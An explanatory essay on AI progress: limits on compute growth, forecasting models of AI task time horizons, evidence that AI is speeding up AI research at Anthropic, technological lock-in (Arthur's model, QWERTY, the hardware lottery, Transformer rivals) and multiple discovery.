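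Even so, the fivefold annual growth in training compute probably can't last much longer. Fitzgerald's four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, far below the 3.6-fold annual growth in spending on training. Spending on training can grow faster than total spending for a while if training takes a larger share of the chips, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, less than 40% more than in 2026. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, the amount of new computing capacity they buy would only roughly double from the year before.

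### Bottlenecks and ballots

Compute growth also depends on how quickly money can be turned into working data centres. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by only about 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Chips are a more serious constraint. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. Neither can expand quickly. Larger sites also take longer to build, so investors have to commit to the next round of spending before they know whether the last one paid off.

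Local voters can refuse a site. In November 2026 Americans in 10 states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

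These votes give a town power over what happens there, but they have probably had little effect on total compute so far. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and a company that loses one vote can build elsewhere or abroad. The effect would be larger if the refusals spread to the places with spare electricity, or if state governments copied them. But a company could meet many voters' objections by paying for its own power plant and using less water, and compute would then grow as fast as before.

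### If compute grew more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system has a 50% time horizon of two hours if METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take human experts two hours (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The same system's 80% horizon is shorter because it has to succeed more often.

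The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which today's algorithms make that compute more effective. F is some function that turns the product of A and C, called effective compute, into a time horizon. The second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues took from the economics of growth, describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The positive number λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

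Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If they improve faster for a time, the remaining ideas become too hard for the current number of experiments, and the rate falls back. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, which gives

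growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant as well. If it stays constant, the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, and halving the growth rate of one halves the growth rate of the other.

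Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon would double about every seven months if compute grew fourfold a year, which matches the trend METR observed up to 2025. If compute only doubled each year, the time horizon would double about every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of published models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that share nearly the same algorithms, so a plot of time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line. The line was roughly straight over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattened somewhat at the top. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for how Meta and Alibaba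 had divided compute between model size and data. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. More importantly, the check concerns only γ and doesn't test whether experiment compute determines how fast algorithms improve.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slow down. Under these projections, AI systems reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend would suggest. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability would come seven years later than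 the trend instead of two.

### What has happened since

In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

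That is well ahead even of the simple trend. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, so a trend that reaches month-long tasks in 2029, doubling every seven months, would reach week-long tasks in late 2027 or 2028. At the present rate, month-long tasks would follow in mid-2027, about six years earlier than in the slowdown forecast.

The slowdown in OpenAI's spending was not due until about 2028, so these results can't show what a slowdown would do. But they cast doubt on the assumption of constant growth that Whitfill and colleagues used to derive their formula. Time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. If they grow in proportion to compute, the growth rate of compute must have nearly doubled too.

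Reinforcement learning may explain part of the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a jump in Epoch's index of AI performance to April 2024 and one in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Around that time, leading labs turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason step by step. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier analysis, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

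The measurements also mostly cover tasks with answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like designing tests or scoring arguments than like fixing a program.

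### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main equations. They assume that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve, partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. They note that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better systems do better research, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

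Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. If research labour grows at that rate, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI labour could grow much faster than a human staff. If compute grows fourfold a year and AI systems raise the growth of effective research labour from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year, the same formula predicts that the time horizon will grow about 55% faster. Even if compute growth then fell from fourfold to twofold, progress would still be about 12% faster than with human researchers and fourfold compute growth. Tenfold growth could not last long, and the formula lets labour substitute for compute without limit, so these figures only illustrate how much the forecast depends on whether humans or AI systems do the research.

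The best evidence that this has begun comes from Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying surveys and internal data on performance, compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

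The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other labs. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

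If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

1. AI capabilities depend on algorithms and on training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
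2. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute also grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is surprisingly close, but people are often wrong about their own productivity. Measured gains are smaller. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. Those with a newer Claude model took about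 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with an older one, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI assistants on one task, so it doesn't measure how much faster either makes people than working without AI.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project took the Anthropic assessment very seriously. In August 2026 the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. They use the term roughly for AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

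They used several methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI systems' judgement about research gave dates around July to September 2027, and extrapolating Anthropic's reports of staff productivity gave mid-2028. They took METR's assessment to mean that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the scenarios with that speed-up. Before the assessment appeared, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on data from the same company and the forecasters name METR's assessment as their biggest single source.

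### Experiments still need chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's team gave AI too much of the credit. Ruling out faster growth in training compute is not enough, because a lab also uses compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and their employer has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

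software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

To double the rate of progress, labour has to rise about 3.5-fold if experiment compute stays fixed, but only twofold if experiment compute also doubles. Allowing for the growth in experiment compute, Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. He says this result does not depend on the exact formula.

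Some of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI and the chips can each be credited with the extra progress. The distinction still matters in practice to anyone trying to influence the pace, because managers decide whether to buy those chips and governments can restrict them. Tadepalli therefore concludes that his result favours rules on research compute.

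Even with plenty of chips, the difficulty of coordinating research might also limit progress. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that millions of automated researchers could still be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. But METR's team saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Neither view has been tested much. To tell how far AI labour can replace compute, a leading lab would have to greatly increase its AI labour while keeping its research compute fixed, and nobody has published such an experiment.

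### Who sets the pace now

When training compute was the main driver of progress, the people who approved the budgets for it had the most influence over the pace. Automated research would move some of that influence to the leaders of AI labs, who decide how to divide chips between paying customers, final training runs and experiments, and how much research to hand over to their own models. They could slow progress by giving experiments fewer chips, without cancelling any data centres, or speed it up without telling anyone outside the lab.

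A limit on the largest training runs would miss much of this activity. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a lab's research compute. A limit on total compute would affect far more, including the AI systems that do research, which run on the same kinds of chips. Its effect would weaken over time as better algorithms let a lab run more of these systems on the hardware it already has.

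Faster progress also leaves outsiders less time to act. If a government takes 18 months to pass a law, and the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every seven months, then by the time the law passes they can handle tasks about six times as long. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, the tasks are 32 times as long.

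## How an early lead can lock in a line of research

What people who control chips choose to run on them depends partly on what others chose earlier. A researcher who builds on the Transformer has free code, tested settings, chips that run it fast and colleagues who know its faults, while one who picks a rare architecture has to do much of the coding and testing alone. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, meaning that an option becomes more useful as more people adopt it. It can make a small early lead permanent, even when the leading option was no better at the start.

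### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur built the standard model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which grew out of a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person picks whichever technology benefits them more at that moment and keeps it for good.

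| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who naturally prefers A | a₁ + r·n(A) | b₁ + r·n(B) |
| Someone who naturally prefers B | a₂ + s·n(A) | b₂ + s·n(B) |

n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people who have already chosen technologies A and B, and r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. Natural preference means that a₁ is larger than b₁, and b₂ is larger than a₂.

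A person who naturally prefers B will choose A anyway once A's payoff is higher. Rearranging the second row of the table gives the lead at which this happens, as the mathematical note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows:

n(A) − n(B) > (b₂ − a₂) / s

The required lead is the strength of the preference divided by the value each earlier adopter adds. By the same reasoning, B attracts everyone once its lead reaches (a₁ − b₁) / r. Beyond either point, all newcomers make the same choice, so the leader's advantage can only grow.

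Suppose a natural preference is worth 10 points, each earlier adopter adds half a point, and anyone facing a tie follows the crowd. Either side then locks in at a lead of 20. Until that happens, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead one step towards A or one step towards B. A's chance of winning at any given lead is therefore the average of its chances one step up and one step down, which makes it a straight line from 0 (when B leads by 20) to 1 (when A does):

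chance that A wins = (A's lead + 20) / 40

From a tie, A and B each have a 50% chance of becoming locked in, which takes 400 arrivals on average. If a funder pays ten people to adopt A at the start, A's chance rises to 75%. If B were already 15 ahead, the same ten people would also raise A's chance by 25 percentage points, from 12.5% to 37.5%.

Once B has locked in, paying ten people to adopt A can reopen the contest only if the funder acts before ten more people join B. If another 100 people join first, B leads by 120. Ten paid adopters reduce the lead to 110, the next newcomer still chooses B, and A's chance stays at zero. To reopen the contest at that point, the funder would have to pay for more than 100 adopters, and the number rises by one with every person who joins B.

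Arthur therefore thinks timing matters most for a government that favours one technology, and that it should support that technology from the outset. After lock-in, a small subsidy has no effect, though a very large one can displace the established technology. A funder of AI research also does not know how big the lead is or where lock-in begins. In a small field, it might take a decade for 400 adopters to arrive, but thousands of people can now try a promising architecture within months of its release.

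Chance also has much less influence when one option is more popular than the other. If 55% of newcomers naturally prefer A and 45% prefer B, A wins from a tie about 98% of the time. A ten-person head start raises B's chance of winning only from 2% to 13%. Stronger increasing returns give chance more influence because one option locks in sooner. If a lead of five were enough for lock-in, B would win 27% of the time without a head start.

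A bad outcome doesn't require an accident. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 points plus 0.1 for each previous adopter, and B is worth 5 plus 0.5 for each. The first person chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the second, and so on. After 100 people have chosen A, it is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 55 if they had all chosen it. The next person still chooses A, because B is worth only 5 without any adopters. A general method that starts badly and improves quickly is in the same position as B.

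The model leaves out things that affect real contests, such as adopters who can wait and owners who cut a technology's price to win users. Arthur found that expectations can strengthen lock-in if people also care about which option will be popular later. But both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off or if users need different things. In cotton spinning, two kinds of machine shared the market until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

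### The typewriter keyboard

Paul David's best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the machine's letters jammed when a typist used neighbouring ones in quick succession, and the typist could not see the damage without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 his backer placed the manufacturing rights with the gun maker Remington, whose mechanics finished the layout.

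QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with only about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival inventors had already built typewriters without typebars, which did not need the QWERTY layout, and one rival keyboard had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

David thinks QWERTY won because people developed touch typing on Remington's keyboard, starting in the late 1880s. Employers bought machines that suited the available typists, and typists learned the keyboard that most employers had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early, and on the wrong system.

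David's claim that QWERTY was the wrong system rests on a comparison with a layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David repeated a report that, in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the Navy reported a 74% rise in output, but Dvorak was by then a Navy commander responsible for finding ways to speed up the Navy's work. In 1956 the US government ran another trial for its typewriters and kept QWERTY.

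In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. In three of the studies they cite, Dvorak typists were 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. Gains of that size make switching much less attractive, because if retraining took 100 hours and made someone 5% faster, they would have to type for 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to get the time back.

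Neil Kay also disputes that QWERTY began as an accident. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would mean striking two neighbouring typebars in a row. It would happen about once every 860 words with QWERTY, every 27 with Dvorak's layout, and every 14 with an alphabetical one. So QWERTY suited the machines of its time very well. That doesn't make it the best layout for a computer, which has no typebars to jam. Arthur thinks lock-in most often happens this way, with people adopting something for good reasons and keeping it after those reasons have gone.

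In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that people tend to run together when they call an outcome path-dependent:

- First degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A country that settles on driving on the right is probably no worse off than one that settles on the left.
- Second degree: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
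- Third degree: people could have known that another option was better and had a workable way to reach it, but they didn't take it.

They regard only the third as an error that anyone could have remedied, and they subtract the cost of organising a switch from its benefits. If persuading every typist and employer to change at once would cost more than the faster typing is worth, staying with QWERTY is not a mistake.

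This standard is demanding but useful for research funders, because they could often pay for the research that would supply the missing knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. Users acting separately can settle on the worse technology because none of them considers what others would learn from their trials. A planner who did consider this could avoid the mistake, so Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this kind of lock-in is remediable in principle.

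### The hardware lottery

AI researchers depend on chips much as typists depended on keyboards. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses the title phrase to describe an idea succeeding because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which waited a long time for suitable hardware.

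Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs by a large table of weights. This operation, matrix multiplication, consists of many small, mostly independent multiplications, so a suitable chip can do thousands at once. The ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s handled instructions one after another and spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. By Hooker's account, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight. Deep networks did not become widely accepted until the 2010s.

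Some people tried to build better machines. Most of the unusual computers of the period suited logic programs written in LISP and Prolog, the main languages of symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules. The company behind one of these computers, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after losing its DARPA funding. Other teams made chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but had too few customers to pay for repeated redesigns.

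The chips that finally worked were graphics processors (GPUs), which were made for video games. A GPU calculates the colours of many points on a screen at once, which takes the same kind of arithmetic as a neural network. Researchers began training networks on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

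But unsuitable chips explain only part of the delay. AlexNet, which won over much of the field to deep learning by winning a 2012 image-recognition contest, took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, or less than a week on two gaming GPUs. The fastest computer in the world in mid-1993, a later Connection Machine, managed about 60 billion operations a second on a standard test. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken about three months, and the 1.2 million labelled photographs in its training set did not yet exist. Better-suited chips might have brought deep learning forward by several years, but probably not by two decades.

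Gamers paid for most of the early development of these graphics chips, with no thought of AI. But the chips were useful to researchers partly because of a deliberate decision. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, credit Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, with making a specialised graphics chip programmable enough for scientific work. One company's design choice thus affected when deep learning took off, though the company made that choice several years before it could have known the effect.

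Chip makers then began designing specifically for neural networks. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can do about 312 trillion operations a second on the matrix multiplications typical of neural networks, but only about 19.5 trillion on ordinary arithmetic. A method that needs other operations can therefore run up to 16 times slower. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

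A new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop when Hooker wrote, and a design pays off only if people still need it more than three years later. Chipmakers therefore design for operations they expect to stay popular. Researchers choose ideas that run fast on the resulting chips, which keeps those operations popular.

### Whether deep learning won on merit

The SIGARCH post also sets out the opposing case, without accepting it. On this view, deep learning won fairly because its results improved as people used more compute. And when everyone uses the same type of hardware, each improvement to the chips or their software helps everyone, and researchers can compare ideas on equal terms.

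Hooker's own history supports the first part of this reply. For decades, symbolic AI had more suitable programming languages, most of the specialised machines and most of the researchers, yet neural networks still overtook it. If a lead in hardware and software were enough to lock in a line of research, neural networks should never have recovered. The hardware of the 1980s and 1990s seems to have affected when they succeeded more than whether they did.

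But symbolic AI was easy to beat once compute became cheap, so researchers can learn little from its defeat about methods that also learn from data but need a different kind of chip. Standard hardware does have benefits, but they go to the people whose ideas fit it. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg worry that nobody uses a different kind of hardware because the software doesn't support it, and nobody writes the software because nobody uses the hardware.

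### Rivals to the Transformer

Comparisons between the Transformer and other learned architectures test this more directly. A Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrent networks and the related state-space models instead keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. Their computation grows only in proportion to length, but the summary can lose details.

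The old LSTM also had to process tokens one at a time, which left most of a GPU unused during training. The Transformer can process a whole training passage at once. That was a large practical advantage, but the Transformer also learned more from each operation. Speed can't explain the measured gap between the two designs described earlier, because that comparison was based on the number of operations, regardless of how fast a chip performed them.

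To compete, designers of recurrent networks had to change them to fit the chips. In 2024 a team including Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of the LSTM, published the xLSTM, which had two kinds of unit. One kind still processed a passage step by step, while the other was designed without that dependence so that a GPU could process the whole passage in parallel. The team's larger model of 2025, with 7 billion weights, used only the parallel kind. Albert Gu and Tri Dao similarly adapted Mamba, their state-space model from 2023. In Mamba-2 they restricted how the memory changes, so that most of the work became matrix multiplication, and the central calculation ran two to eight times faster.

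These changes had a drawback. In the xLSTM team's experiments, only the unit they later dropped could reliably solve certain problems that require tracking a changing state, such as determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Later designs have recovered some of this ability, but the chips clearly influenced which features researchers kept.

The redesigned rivals do well:

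- In 2024 a team at Nvidia led by Roger Waleffe trained models with 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. A pure Mamba-2 model matched the Transformer on many tests but was worse at copying from its input or looking something up in it, as in a phone book. A hybrid in which only about 7% of the layers used attention beat the Transformer by 2.65 points on average across 12 standard tests.
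- In 2025 the xLSTM team compared its design with Transformers at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion weights, and found that the xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute.
- Later that year the Chinese company Moonshot trained a hybrid and a Transformer with 48 billion weights each on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid, called Kimi Linear, did better overall, and could write up to six times faster when working with very long texts.

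The xLSTM and Kimi Linear results call for some caution because each team was testing its own invention. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, released a very large hybrid model in January 2025 but returned to full attention that October with its M2 model. Its staff said the hybrid had proved worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale, a weakness that the standard tests of the time had missed. They also said the software for the alternatives to full attention was much less mature, which is the kind of disadvantage that increasing returns would produce.

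Even so, a redesigned recurrent network at least roughly keeps up with the Transformer, while the plain LSTM fell far behind. Much of the old gap must therefore have come from the LSTM's design rather than from recurrence itself. Any lock-in here was weak, because small teams built a serious rival despite seven years of near-total dominance by the Transformer, and large companies adopted parts of the rival's design.

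These comparisons suggest that AI developers are not stuck with the Transformer. But every design compared relies on matrix multiplication, so the results don't show whether developers are stuck with the wider family of methods that suit GPUs.

### What harmful lock-in would look like

Suppose a new method matches a Transformer's performance with a tenth of the operations, but none of them are matrix multiplications. On a chip like the A100, those operations could run 16 times slower, so the new method would take 1.6 times as long and look worse in any comparison of time or cost. On a chip built for it, it might be ten times faster than the Transformer. Researchers could look for such cases by counting operations and movements of data, then estimating the speed on a simulated chip. They would need to do this at several model sizes to check that the advantage doesn't shrink with scale.

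A positive result would show that current hardware keeps researchers from seeing a better option. For this to be a remediable error, the gain would also have to exceed the cost of new chips, new software and retraining, and developers would have to know this and still not switch. That seems unlikely for a tenfold gain. A company that spends over $100 billion a year on infrastructure could afford to develop a new chip and its software on its own, even if they cost several billion dollars, and it would have a very strong reason to do so before its rivals.

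Harmful lock-in is more plausible where the gain from switching is small, or where it goes to people who don't buy the chips. A 20% saving might not repay one company for leaving the standard tools, even if it would repay the industry as a whole. An architecture that is easier to inspect might benefit the public far more than the company that pays for it. But the most likely problem is that researchers never learn that an alternative is better, because they rarely retest a method that fails on a GPU at small scale.

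### Do AI research tools loosen lock-in?

AI agents now do much of the programming that once made an unfamiliar architecture hard to try. In Arthur's formula, this could weaken lock-in. Each adopter in the earlier example added half a point, largely through the code and know-how they left behind. If agents can easily reproduce that work, each earlier adopter might add only a tenth of a point. Lock-in would then require a lead of 100 instead of 20, and would take 10,000 arrivals on average instead of 400. A technology that had locked in with a lead of 60 would no longer be locked in, because that lead would add only six points, less than the ten-point natural preference for its rival.

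Agents could also speed up lock-in. If they work much better with popular tools, because they were trained on more examples of them, each earlier adopter could be worth a full point. A lead of ten would then be enough for lock-in, which would come after 100 arrivals on average. Lukas Twist and colleagues found signs of this in 2025, when they asked language models to write the initial code for projects to which the programming language Python was poorly suited. The models still used Python in 58% of cases, more than any other language. Those models are now old, and users can ask for a different language, but many will accept the default.

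AI agents may give existing projects another advantage. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) describes how agents are starting to use specifications, code, tests and logs to plan and check later changes. She expects AI-based software production to create new path dependencies. She is writing about software in general, but a lab with ten years of records from training Transformers can give its agents far more to work with than a group starting on something new.

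Many of the reasons researchers stay with a familiar approach are social. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) points to reviewers who trained in the established methods, the years doctoral students spend mastering those methods, and grant agencies that want preliminary results. AI agents could help with the last two, because they don't need years to learn an unfamiliar branch of mathematics and can produce preliminary results for very little money. Reviewers' scepticism may be harder to overcome, particularly if the reviewer is a model trained on the same literature.

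Mabrok also compares science to an algorithm that always takes the steepest step downhill and ends up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. Automated research could do this faster than people. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose and test programs, had sped up one of the main calculations in training its Gemini models by 23% and cut their total training time by 1%. This useful saving also makes the existing approach slightly harder to beat.

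The same kind of system could search more widely. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest using AI to design chips and algorithms together, so that neither has to fit an existing version of the other. This would make candidates much easier to find, and early tests would need little computing power, but the large training runs that show whether a candidate keeps improving with scale would still take many chips. An agent told to lower a Transformer's loss by the end of the week will probably adjust the Transformer rather than try a different method. Someone has to ask for a comparison with a method that may look worse in its first few tests, and then pay for the larger tests.

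## Whether someone else would have found it anyway

If one lab never pays for those larger tests, another lab might, and then the first lab's decision affects only the date. Sociologists have argued for a century about how often people are replaceable in this way. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They thought an invention becomes close to certain once its components exist. Given railways and electric motors, they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (Kelly (2010) quotes them in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*.)

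The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that multiple discovery is the normal case and that discoveries made only once need explaining. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he suggests that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even when only one person seems to have made them. Many would-be multiples leave no trace because people drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it. Kelly cites the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who abandoned a set of questions after seeing several other authors start on them.

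*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Its authors work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs. They argue that inventions often appear in several places soon after becoming possible, and conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever anyone chooses. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. But the Aztecs had no iron tools or wheeled vehicles, which Europeans had used for over 2,000 years. The comparison fits the idea that societies tend to solve similar problems in similar ways much better than it fits any claim about when they solve them.

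Merton himself was more careful, saying in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified well. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warns that if funders cut the number of people searching, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

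### What the lists leave out

Any count of multiple discoveries depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same one. According to the magazine Asterisk, the invention of the light-emitting diode could be dated to 1927, 1962 or 1968, depending on whether the first working device, its reinvention by American companies or the first practical display counts as the invention. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, applied several standards to about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. About 55% had at least a second serious attempt or a second description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, but only 38% had more than one success or near-success.

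The transistor meets the looser standard because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar device in 1926. But he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of his time, so his patent is poor evidence that the world would have had transistors by 1950 without Bell Labs. Kelly reports that two German physicists in Paris independently made a transistor soon after Bell Labs did, which is much better evidence.

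Even in a very clear case of simultaneous discovery, the teams' work can differ in important ways. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately worked out a formula that was essential for building a nuclear bomb. Kelly says the historian Spencer Weart compared their versions and found different notation, assumptions and emphasis. Four teams treated the formula as mere theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb.

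A list of multiples also can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that start from all the results in a field. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of scientists said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies that about 2.5% would be beaten over the course of a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein structure before they publish it, more than one team had independently worked on the same structure in 2.9% of cases. Among US patent applications, the share was about 0.02%.

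These rates are compatible with the 1966 survey, in which over 60% of the scientists had been scooped at some point in their careers. If each project has a 2.5% chance of being scooped, someone who completes 40 projects has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

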